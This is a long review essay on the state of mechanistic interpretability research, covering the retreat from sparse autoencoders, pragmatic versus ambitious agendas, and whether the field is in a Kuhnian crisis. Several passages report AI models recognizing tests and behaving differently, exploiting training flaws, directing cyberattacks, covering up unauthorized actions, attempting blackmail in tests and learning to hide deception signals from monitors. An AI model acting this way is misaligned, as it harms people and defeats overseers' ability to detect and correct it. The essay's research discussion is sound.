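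Using neurons also keeps more of the earlier work than the other two approaches. Patching, attribution graphs and automated labels still work on neurons, and the original curve circuits were made of them. Parameter decomposition keeps more of the theory, since its components can overlap across neurons as superposition requires. Researchers might eventually use it to explain attention and MLP layers in the same terms, but it has not yet produced a finding about a widely used model comparable to the one on unlearning. Sparse training produces the clearest circuits, but only in networks that nobody uses.

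No proposed replacement is generally accepted. Both Goodfire studies describe work on neurons as "normal science", which suggests that the researchers think the field's foundations are ready to build on. Some OpenAI employees called Cammarata's essay historic, but one observer quoted by thezvi said that most of the excitement came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field thought it was fine. Teams at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic's fellowship program all published evidence for neurons within a year, which is more independent support than weight components or sparsely trained networks have. But when Shone and Dunlap surveyed the field's tools in November 2026, they found that most still used learned features, directions in the residual stream or models that describe activations, and that few used neurons.

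## Why research teams moved away from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and Anthropic's team reported a broader shift away from decomposing models in December 2026. Neither team had a generally accepted replacement. Teams can leave a line of research because its methods have failed or because other work has become more urgent. Many physicists went to work on radar in the early 1940s, for example, without losing confidence in quantum mechanics. Only the failure of its methods counts directly against a paradigm, so the reasons each team gave matter more than the move itself.

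### Google DeepMind's decision of March 2025

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". In their own experiment, linear probes had beaten SAE latents at detecting harmful requests. They found this disheartening but would not have changed course because of it alone. Other teams had reported similarly disappointing results in probing, unlearning and steering. The few successes against fair baselines mostly came from niche or contrived settings, such as recognizing regular expressions (text-search patterns). They could conclude little from any single failure, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited the method. But they reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

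Smith and colleagues had hoped that a dictionary's latents would match a true set of concepts inside the model. They thought existing dictionaries were clearly far from this, and they weren't sure that such a set exists. They had also hoped, more modestly, that an imperfect dictionary could still help people find out, for instance, whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. They thought the field's large investment made most sense if dictionaries were going to transform the rest of interpretability. Once that looked unlikely, they suspected that the field was investing too much in them.

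Although these reasons all concern the method, the team kept sparse autoencoders in its toolkit and admitted that it could not easily tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. It would consider returning to them if someone made significant progress on the main faults, and it named the nested Matryoshka design as promising. It also wanted other researchers to continue, so long as they studied the method's limits instead of pushing for slightly better reconstruction. Kuhn described communities that set a problem aside for later researchers with better tools, but here a single team set it aside for the time being.

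### Proxy tasks and method minimalism

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further and gave up its old goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. That goal is now often called *ambitious* interpretability. Its new approach, *pragmatic* interpretability, aims at measurable progress on problems that matter for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work).

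A project needs a *North Star*, which is a stepping-stone toward making AGI safe, and a *proxy task*, which is an objective test that researchers can run on today's models. For example, people can't find out whether a future model is safe if it behaves differently when tested. The North Star is to stop models from doing this, and the proxy task is to suppress the behavior in a current model that does it. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

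The team also supports research driven by curiosity, but recommends limiting it, ideally to about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the finding. In one project it supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing, with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. Given the word "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. The researchers therefore suspected that the base model could already backtrack but couldn't tell when to do it. They tested this by letting the base model write the solutions while the reasoning model only signaled when to backtrack, and the pair recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This result doesn't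 depend on the superposition hypothesis.

The team calls Nanda's advice to try simple methods before complicated ones *method minimalism*. It allows dictionary methods. The team would count attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has the trained transcoders needed to make them.

### The verdict on 2024

The December post is harsh about the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. The team had hoped for a readable description of any activation, but in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it felt it had learned little about whether this was possible. It found designs that reduced reconstruction error, and zero error would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slightly more accurate dictionary would make possible. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post, that he began to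 learn more once the team asked what it could do with the technique.

This is stronger evidence of lost confidence than the March decision. The team had developed gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, two of the clearest successes of 2024 by the field's own scores. Its members were now calling that period a tactical mistake, because they could not tell from the scores whether they were making progress. In Kuhn's account, normal scientists don't usually lose faith in their measuring instruments, even when their results disappoint them.

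The post also lists technical problems, including persistent dictionary error, features that seem to be spread over several layers, and self-repair, which makes ablation hard to interpret. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made progress only on the clear part. It also sees new opportunities, because newer models recognize tests and exploit flaws in their training, which earlier models hardly did, so researchers can study such behavior directly. The team takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five years, so it especially values work that produces results early. It says it would want frequent practical feedback even if AGI were twenty years away.

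The team wants complete reverse engineering to be one bet among many. It doesn't say that this work is useless or should stop, and it can't rule out that the effort will succeed with more time. Its members disagree about how much undirected science the field needs. They answer "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are simply giving up, since they have given up on full reverse engineering but not on safety. They also accept that their approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It therefore doesn't offer a rival account of what a network's parts are, which a replacement paradigm would have to do.

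### Anthropic's change of priorities

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. He wrote that this goal had often seemed very distant, but that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to describe models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

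One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may be losing their easiest way to monitor a model, reading what it writes while it reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers who can't rely on the text need tools that inspect activations. Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in its situation influenced its decision.

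These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that dictionaries failed. Still, a complete and reliable list of a model's features would be ideal for both jobs, so if Anthropic had been close to having one, new incidents would have been a reason to speed up the old plan. The team instead looked for other kinds of description, which suggests that it didn't expect to have such a list soon. This is an inference from the team's behavior, and it is much weaker evidence than DeepMind's explicit verdict.

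Work on dictionaries continued during the year of the shift. Anthropic published its study of lookalike latents in May 2026 and the work on averaged activations in June. Both appeared in collections of informal notes, which Anthropic asked readers to treat like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

The two companies' teams also work differently. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's group, then five people, follows its curiosity and uses an objective task mainly as a check at the end. Its work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it attempt blackmail. A team that only wanted to stop the remarks could have declared success and missed the more important finding. DeepMind's team thinks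 this freedom suits a group with good judgment and early access to new models, and is riskier for others.

### The case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after the DeepMind post. He described it as his personal opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

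Gao compares practical methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and together they can be misleading. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program's whole state, often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. He thinks full understanding would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behavior, such as when a model might be either honest or scheming. He also expects AGI to differ greatly from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. People who understand why a method works have a better idea of when it will fail.

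Gao agrees with DeepMind that a field needs feedback but thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values guessed from its explanation and measure how much the model's performance drops. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work up to stricter ones. A more rigorous paper may then report a circuit that looks no more impressive than an older one, which discourages rigor, so Gao wants the field to reward it.

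Gao cites the size of his team's circuits as evidence of progress. Every head in the indirect-object circuit has 64 channels, while his team's circuits for behaviors of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team's circuits also pass a harder test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average value over general training text instead of over similar sentences. But his team trained special models to get these circuits, while Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, and Gao accepts that this complicates the comparison. He hopes to build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and continue from there.

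His list of promising directions also includes circuit tracing, which uses dictionaries, and parameter decomposition, which doesn't. So a researcher can stay committed to ambitious interpretability while treating the standard sparse autoencoder as only one possible tool.

One commenter asked Gao what full understanding would be, since a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic if strong but incomplete evidence is enough. This is a good objection to treating complete understanding as a reachable goal, but Gao's tests can measure progress even if no one reaches it.

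Another commenter thought the pragmatic approach was limited. If developers find a signal of deception and train a model to reduce it, the model may learn to hide the signal and go on deceiving people. Researchers who understand where the deception comes from might be able to correct the cause. DeepMind's team acknowledges part of this problem, warning that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly plan to lie.

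### Curiosity and practical scores

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for their use. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and that a demand for results within ten years might have discouraged them. Others replied that small practical steps account for nearly all progress.

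*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) made a similar case at an interpretability workshop that month. David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, described how around 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were using their fine glass for spectacles, which was practical and very valuable work. Galileo ground his own lenses from Murano glass and showed the Venetian Senate how a telescope could reveal distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity had a purpose, because he had hoped to inform the dispute over whether the Earth goes around the Sun. Bau agreed and changed the text.

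The corrected story supports a middle position, since Galileo had no practical task but knew from theory which observations would matter. Ambitious interpretability needs similar guidance. Such examples also favor curiosity unfairly, because people remember Galileo and forget most of those whose curiosity led nowhere. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs, but argues that the field already has plenty of it because researchers enjoy it so much.

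*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a little-noticed forum post, argues that practical tests put researchers who study a model's internals at a disadvantage, because they must do extra work and are compared with people who only adjust prompts. It warns that if scores decide which projects continue, projects that teach people something about the model but lose to a simple baseline will disappear. The post cites natural language autoencoders, whose explanations are untraceable and sometimes invented, as work that may neither teach people about the model nor do well on practical tests. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a more sympathetic review, warns that the harder researchers work to raise a score on a proxy task, the less that score may reflect their real goal.

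DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as the hidden-objective game does. Researchers can also use a theory to predict the effect of an intervention and then check the prediction. This answers much of the criticism, and natural language autoencoders did improve AI agents' results in that game. But predicting one behavior requires far less than explaining how the whole network works. Researchers who judged their methods only by such tests could keep improving them without ever determining what a network's parts are.

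### Skeptics of the whole program

Some critics never expected the program to work. The earlier post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* grew out of a talk at which a listener asked what the point of the research was, and the speaker found it hard to answer. Induction heads, for instance, seemed to show only that researchers might be on their way to explaining how a language model matches text patterns. The post also acknowledges that most interpretability research wasn't trying to be useful yet.

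In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of work had failed to give insight into AI behavior because the field rests on a mistaken assumption. They were partly responding to Amodei's essay, in which he hoped for something like an MRI for AI within five to ten years. A commenter on the DeepMind post called the disappointing outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of genius worship around Chris Olah. The commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of AI safety research problems.

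The skeptics can fairly say they predicted the trouble with sparse autoencoders, but the claim that the field has produced no insight is too strong. Researchers worked out how a small network does modular addition, and steering helped explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so well on its safety tests. A failed prediction about sparse autoencoders also doesn't show that every way of dividing up a network will fail.

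In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford replies to several doubts about the field. One is that the best models must be uninterpretable because quality and interpretability conflict. Another is that faithful explanations become too complex to use as systems grow. Potts calls skepticism healthy but thinks there are persuasive replies to both. The evidence on the first doubt is mixed. Cammarata's retrained image classifier is evidence that quality and interpretability don't always conflict, but Gao's weight-sparse models need a great deal of computing to achieve clear circuits.

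In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools to design AI systems people understand, but it is unsure whether they can do so before superintelligent models are widely used. Goodfire's business depends on their success, so its optimism is weak evidence, though its investors evidently share it.

### How the field divides its effort

There is no exact count of how many people work on each approach, but Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* gives 30–60 for a mixed category that includes pragmatic work. At the midpoints of these ranges, reverse engineering has about three times as many people. The categories are loose, and Lee Sharkey appears in both, but the survey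 is recent enough to list DeepMind's December post among the critiques of reverse engineering. DeepMind's team also thought that most of the field was not taking a pragmatic approach.

Investors have also kept funding interpretability outside the large AI companies. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to the text of Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline has a different figure. The company uses interpretability to look for scientific discoveries inside models and to retrain them, so its investors aren't backing sparse autoencoders in particular. Shone and Dunlap were studying neurons as part of Anthropic's fellowship program only ten days before Anthropic announced its new priorities.

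A few teams can still make a change look like a consensus. Sharkey and colleagues came from at least a dozen organizations, but DeepMind and Anthropic have unusual access to new models, and other groups rely on dictionaries and training that people at these companies provide. The same people also contributed to much of the evidence. Six of the eight people who signed the March 2025 decision also signed Google DeepMind's post in December. Josh Engels, another author of the December post, had co-led the probing study that did much to damage the method's reputation, with Nanda as a senior author. Subhash Kantamneni, the study's other lead, later helped lead Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues). Lindsey commented on drafts of both DeepMind's post and Gao's reply. These connections don't make the findings wrong, but several announcements from people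 who work together are weaker evidence of a consensus than the same number from unconnected researchers.

Retelling can make a decision sound even broader. Hendrycks and Hiscott's article on the AI Frontiers website correctly says that DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders. The newsletter version says "mechanistic interpretability" instead, but the team did not announce that broader change until more than six months later. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that researchers gave up hope of one true technique, even one based on actually understanding models. This fairly describes DeepMind's team, but Gao and many others were still looking for a way to understand the whole network.

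## Normal science, crisis or no paradigm yet: the arguments

The split between researchers who set sparse autoencoders aside and those who kept looking for a network's parts is a crisis only if the two groups shared a paradigm beforehand. Lee Sharkey argued that they did in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, published in June 2025. He called the post, which he had first given as a talk at Google DeepMind, vague and handwavy, but its argument is definite enough to test:

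1. The field has never been preparadigmatic, because it inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and *connectionism*, the study of thought as the activity of networks of simple units.
2. Within that inherited paradigm, the field has had two *waves*, or smaller paradigms of its own.
3. The second wave entered a crisis in 2025.

Sharkey supports the first premise by pointing out that neuroscientists and connectionists already thought that networks represent things, that one representation can be spread across many neurons, and that networks build abstract representations out of simpler ones. The methods match too. Researchers who label a neuron by the inputs that activate it most are doing what Hubel and Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and ablation corresponds to burning or cooling brain tissue. The results also look alike. Neuroscientists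 reported a neuron for the actress Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported one for Donald Trump in 2021.

Sharkey dates the first wave of mechanistic interpretability from about 2012 to 2021. Some machine learning researchers then doubted that neural networks contained any understandable structure, so just documenting such structure was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons caused a crisis in that wave. The second wave began in 2022 with the toy model of superposition, and researchers turned from single neurons to dictionary latents.

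Sharkey supports the third premise by listing anomalies that the second wave had not resolved, including feature splitting, absorption, circular features and the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. He adds that researchers' various ways of handling a representation that spans several layers or attention heads are inconsistent with one another. In his view, Google DeepMind's disappointing results of March 2025 tipped the field into crisis. He accepts that some researchers felt no crisis and were still doing good work with dictionaries.

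Sharkey has a stake in this diagnosis, since his team at Goodfire develops parameter decomposition, which he suggests could contribute to a third wave. His argument for the method is mainly conceptual. He says it would let researchers define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, and that it couldn't leave a mechanism out because the components must add up to the original weights. One commenter replied that it might still leave a large component that nobody can explain. Sharkey also wrote that a theory isn't enough to make a paradigm, and that a third wave would need experiments, better methods and a new consensus.

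He also conceded that if interpretability is a branch of machine learning rather than neuroscience, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because its researchers have had to fight for acceptance and are still establishing agreed facts and practices. He considers the choice between these views subjective, and prefers the neuroscience one partly because of how he came to the field.

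Kuhn allowed for small paradigms. All physicists learn quantum mechanics, for example, but specialists learn different applications of it, so a change in one application can be a revolution for a single specialty. Sharkey goes further by suggesting that normal science itself consists of small paradigm shifts, whereas Kuhn described it as cumulative work that doesn't aim at novelty. On Sharkey's view, the same events could be a crisis for people who train dictionaries and ordinary progress for the larger tradition, so anyone who claims there is a crisis has to specify whose it is.

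### Whether the field inherited a paradigm

A commenter with a neuroscience background thought some of these parallels were superficial. Researchers in nearly every science increase or decrease something to see what happens, so ablation would probably exist in interpretability even without computational neuroscience. The theoretical ideas mostly date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped heavily, and it is hard to say which field an idea belonged to. The commenter found other parallels more convincing, such as using dimensionality reduction to look for cycles among activations. The commenter concluded that computational neuroscience is the best candidate if one has to choose an existing paradigm other than machine learning, but that this is a low bar.

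Sharkey's own history gives another reason for doubt. Perhaps as early as 1998, neuroscientists had observed cells that respond to several unrelated things, a property they called *mixed selectivity*. Yet polysemantic neurons caused a crisis in interpretability two decades later. Sharkey calls this a curious deviation from the inherited paradigm, but people trained in that paradigm would have expected such neurons.

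In his postscript, Kuhn wrote that a paradigm governs a group of people, not a subject, and that members of such a group have similar educations and have read the same literature. ARENA's published interpretability topics include induction heads and linear probes but no neuroscience. Interpretability researchers seem to have borrowed ideas from neuroscientists without joining their community.

This weakens the claim that the field has *never* been preparadigmatic, but Sharkey's other premises can hold without it. A group with no paradigm in 2018 could have developed one by 2024 from circuits, superposition and sparse autoencoders.

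### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Sharkey thinks the inheritance was unfortunate, because computational neuroscience has made slow progress on brains. One of his critics cited an experiment that suggests the methods may be partly to blame. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check each result against how it actually works. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and they treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors.

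They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected only some of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding numbers, and none is specific to a game, but a careless researcher might conclude from the results that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

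Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but did little to explain how the chip processes information.

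Interpretability researchers face the same danger when they label a latent by the texts that activate it, as Anthropic's two similar-looking latents for "green" show. But Jonas and Kording also thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running a game. Circuit researchers choose narrow tasks for this reason, and Nanda and colleagues did recover the algorithm that a small network uses for modular addition. The chip experiment is a good reason to distrust these methods on broad behaviors, where many mechanisms operate at once. It doesn't settle whether the field has a paradigm, since a paradigm can have poor methods.

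### The dispute over the word "mechanistic"

Another commenter complained that Sharkey's history omitted explainable AI, an older field that had already discussed many of the same problems. The commenter found the failure of dictionary latents unsurprising and thought the real question was why the community took so long to notice it.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace this division to a historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analyzing the insides of language models since at least 2016, and had run a popular workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish his work on circuits from *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer and which many researchers had come to distrust. Circuit analysis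 was new in computer vision, but when Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already using probes, studying attention heads and intervening on neurons.

The newcomers often came from outside NLP, and many of them worried that AI could threaten human survival. Until the middle of 2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many NLP researchers never saw it. When they began publishing at academic conferences, some NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use by 2024:

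- research that identifies the causal steps inside a model between its input and output
- any research that examines a model's internals
- any research by the community that grew up around Olah's work
- any interpretability research at all

The third meaning describes people instead of methods. In one of his guides, Nanda avoided a strict definition and said the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He classified activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper he credited with the technique. A year later, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found the boundary still blurred, with many researchers now counting probes as mechanistic although probes are older than the term.

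The critics are right that some lessons were available early. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that badly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they developed better controls. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with automated scores for dictionary latents. A community that doesn't read work in neighboring fields will find more anomalies, because an anomaly is a result the community didn't expect.

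This history gives the preparadigmatic reading only limited support. The competing schools Kuhn described held incompatible views of their subject, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe found that these two communities had largely similar goals and methods. The division between them was mainly social. NLP researchers have also adopted the label "mechanistic", partly because it attracts students and funding.

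### No paradigm, or no good one

Adam Shai suspected that people who call the field preparadigmatic usually mean that it has no *good* paradigm. The commenter TsviBT used the word in roughly that way, and asked Sharkey what else to call a field with no satisfactory way to start on the problems that matter. Someone suggested saying that the field lacks good paradigms. The reply was that researchers need a single word, because such fields have enough in common to need a particular approach to research. The two sides barely disagreed about interpretability, and the exchange is consistent with Sharkey's view that the field has a paradigm that is not very good.

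The person who suggested the plainer wording had already written an essay on the subject. It judges a paradigm by whether the evidence supports it, whether it applies to many different cases, and whether later researchers can build on it. The essay gave the field's main candidates these scores out of five:

| Candidate | Evidence | Generality | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformers | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
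| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition hypothesis | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mathematical framework, which divides attention heads into QK and OV circuits, scored best but operates at too low a level. The essay compares it to a complete account of an organism's chemistry, which wouldn't reveal whether the organism has goals. The linear representation hypothesis scored badly because it rarely predicts anything in advance. If researchers can't find a direction for a concept, the data might be poor, or the model might represent the concept another way. The essay presents superposition as basically correct, but without enough evidence to reject the alternatives. For instance, sparse autoencoders might just sort activations into clusters. If a model represents animals by the lengths of their legs and tails, an autoencoder could find a latent for each species without finding one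 for leg length.

These are one person's scores, and the criteria are not quite Kuhn's. Kuhn required a paradigm to leave researchers plenty to do, and superposition received full marks for that. He didn't require a paradigm to be true. Eighteenth-century chemists shared the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and it guided much successful research before they abandoned it. By Kuhn's standard, the essay is better evidence that the field has a flawed paradigm than that it has none.

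### Kuhn's signs of a crisis

Kuhn listed several symptoms of a crisis. Competing versions of the theory multiply, and scientists become willing to try anything, express their discontent openly, and turn to philosophy and debate the fundamentals of their field. By the early 1770s, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists studying gases. The theory held that metals lose phlogiston when roasted, yet they gain weight, and one proposed explanation was that phlogiston has negative weight. Shortly before Heisenberg's breakthrough in quantum mechanics, Wolfgang Pauli expressed his discontent by writing that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics.

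Interpretability has several of these symptoms. Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis to allow features with several dimensions, Cammarata proposed replacing it with recursive generalization, and Sharkey wants to make mechanisms more fundamental than features. Google DeepMind's team openly called its earlier work on dictionaries a tactical mistake.

Debate over fundamentals is also easy to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and notes that its researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for researchers to settle what it means to explain a network. It compares the field to psychology during its replication crisis, when many published findings turned out to be false positives. Psychologists responded by registering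 their plans in advance and using larger samples. That comparison suggests a different problem from the crises Kuhn described, because better statistics can fix false positives without a change of theory.

The field has turned to philosophy, but this is harder to interpret as a symptom of crisis, because Kuhn meant scientists turning to philosophy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that philosophers should be lasting partners in clarifying the field's concepts and methods. Most of these researchers, however, work in philosophy departments.

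*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is a better example, since Ayonrinde works at the UK AI Security Institute. Wang and colleagues called a circuit faithful if it reproduced the full model's behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter test, in which the intermediate steps of an explanation must also match the activations inside the model. They also think the whole field depends on a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which is that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize beyond their training data. Kuhn observed that scientists with a secure paradigm rarely need to state such assumptions. But philosophical work on interpretability had begun by 2023, before the disappointing results, so the trouble with sparse autoencoders can't have caused all of it.

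Another of Kuhn's observations counts somewhat against a crisis. In his examples, scientists felt failure acutely because they had thought the problem was solved or nearly solved. Failure on a new kind of problem, he wrote, is often disappointing but never surprising. Detecting harmful requests and steering models were fairly new problems for sparse autoencoders. Their failure at their original purpose, producing a stable list of features, should therefore matter more. But practical importance can also turn an anomaly into a source of crisis, as it did in astronomy when errors in the old theory held up calendar reform. Concern about AI safety may have had a similar effect.

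### Three readings and the record

No experimental result can decide between normal science and crisis by itself. Kuhn thought that any puzzle in normal science could look like evidence against the theory to someone with a different attitude. Lavoisier, for example, saw evidence against phlogiston theory where Priestley saw a puzzle that the theory had solved. The clearest difference is how people react to failure. In normal science, they blame the scientist rather than the theory.

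Crisis is also hard to distinguish from the absence of a paradigm. Kuhn wrote that research in the two conditions is very similar, except that in a crisis the disagreement is narrower and more clearly defined. The three readings therefore predict different patterns:

| What to check | Normal science | Crisis | No paradigm yet | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems | Researchers copy them | Researchers copy them but begin to question them | Each school has its own | Many researchers copy the same circuits, and some now question them |
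| Response to failure | Blame the researcher or the recipe | Blame the method or theory | Blame the rival school's foundations | Blamed the recipe in 2024 and the method from 2025 |
| Versions of the theory | Few | Multiply around a particular problem | Many from the start | Multiplied, mainly over what a network's parts are |
| Standards | Shared | Lose support | Never shared | Dictionary scores lost support; circuit scores never had a common standard |
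| Basic terms | Rarely discussed | Newly disputed | Always disputed | "Feature" never had an agreed definition |

Normal science fits the work on dictionaries in 2024, when researchers fixed shrinkage and dead latents without doubting that there were features to find, but it fits what followed poorly. The first three rows fit a crisis better than the other readings. Researchers still build on induction heads and the indirect-object circuit, and they disagree mainly about how to divide a network into parts. But that question is so basic that calling the disagreement narrow understates it.

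The last two rows are the best evidence that no mature paradigm had formed. A crisis should disturb standards and definitions that used to be secure, but researchers never agreed on how to measure a circuit's faithfulness or on what a feature is. Sharkey could reply that scientists can share a paradigm without being able to define its terms. Kuhn reported that a chemist and a physicist, asked whether a helium atom is a molecule, gave opposite answers without hesitation, each relying on the problems of their own field. But they belonged to different communities, and each definition worked well in its own field. Interpretability researchers disagree within one community, and the ambiguity affects whether they count an experiment as a success.

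Recent surveys don't describe a single ruling paradigm either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* divides the field into three "complementary paradigms". One covers all explanation of ordinary trained models, whether by sparse autoencoders, circuits or models that describe activations. Another covers networks that engineers design to be understandable. These are closer to divisions of labor than to Kuhn's paradigms, which compete until one wins. The survey's use of the word therefore doesn't show that the field has rival schools.

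Comparing the field with Kuhn's pattern can also prove only so much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), scholars dispute whether any revolution has strictly followed that pattern, and even what a Kuhnian revolution would be. If the standard cases from physics and chemistry fit the pattern only loosely, a field with about a decade of history could easily fit two readings at once.

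### Interpretability as engineering

All three readings assume that interpretability is a science whose members want a correct account of neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes that aim to mechanistic interpretability, which it describes as a search for the one true algorithm behind a model's behavior. It contrasts this with pragmatic approaches, which judge an explanation by its usefulness for a particular goal. A field that takes a pragmatic approach is closer to engineering. If a linear probe detects harmful requests better than a dictionary does, an engineer can use the probe without deciding whether the superposition hypothesis is true.

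This reading explains how Google DeepMind's team could give up near-complete reverse engineering without a new account of a network's parts, which is otherwise awkward for Kuhn. He thought that people who give up a paradigm because of contrary evidence alone, with no replacement, leave science for a different occupation. On his terms, the team's decision looks more like a change of occupation than a scientific revolution.

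The engineering reading fits other groups less well. Gao's team trains models to have circuits that are easier to understand, though nobody would use these models in practice, and this makes sense only as science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also classify interpretability as a natural science, though a strange one. Researchers know every weight in a network and can repeat any experiment exactly, but still have to study the network by observation, as a biologist studies an animal.

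People also disagree about whether a shift toward engineering would be good. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, quotes the biologist Carl Woese's warning that a society which lets biology become an engineering discipline, changing living things without trying to understand them, is a danger to itself. But the essay also notes that people built steam engines before they understood thermodynamics and used vaccines before the germ theory of disease. Kuhn thought too much concern with useful problems could hold a science back, because scientists make progress by choosing problems their existing techniques can almost solve, and urgent problems are often not of that kind.

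### What the label changes for a researcher

Shai asked Sharkey what an average researcher should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm rather than none. Sharkey wasn't sure the distinction affected anyone's choices. He might once have advised people to learn more computational neuroscience. He now thinks this would have saved the field only a little time, and that interpretability has become the better source of ideas.

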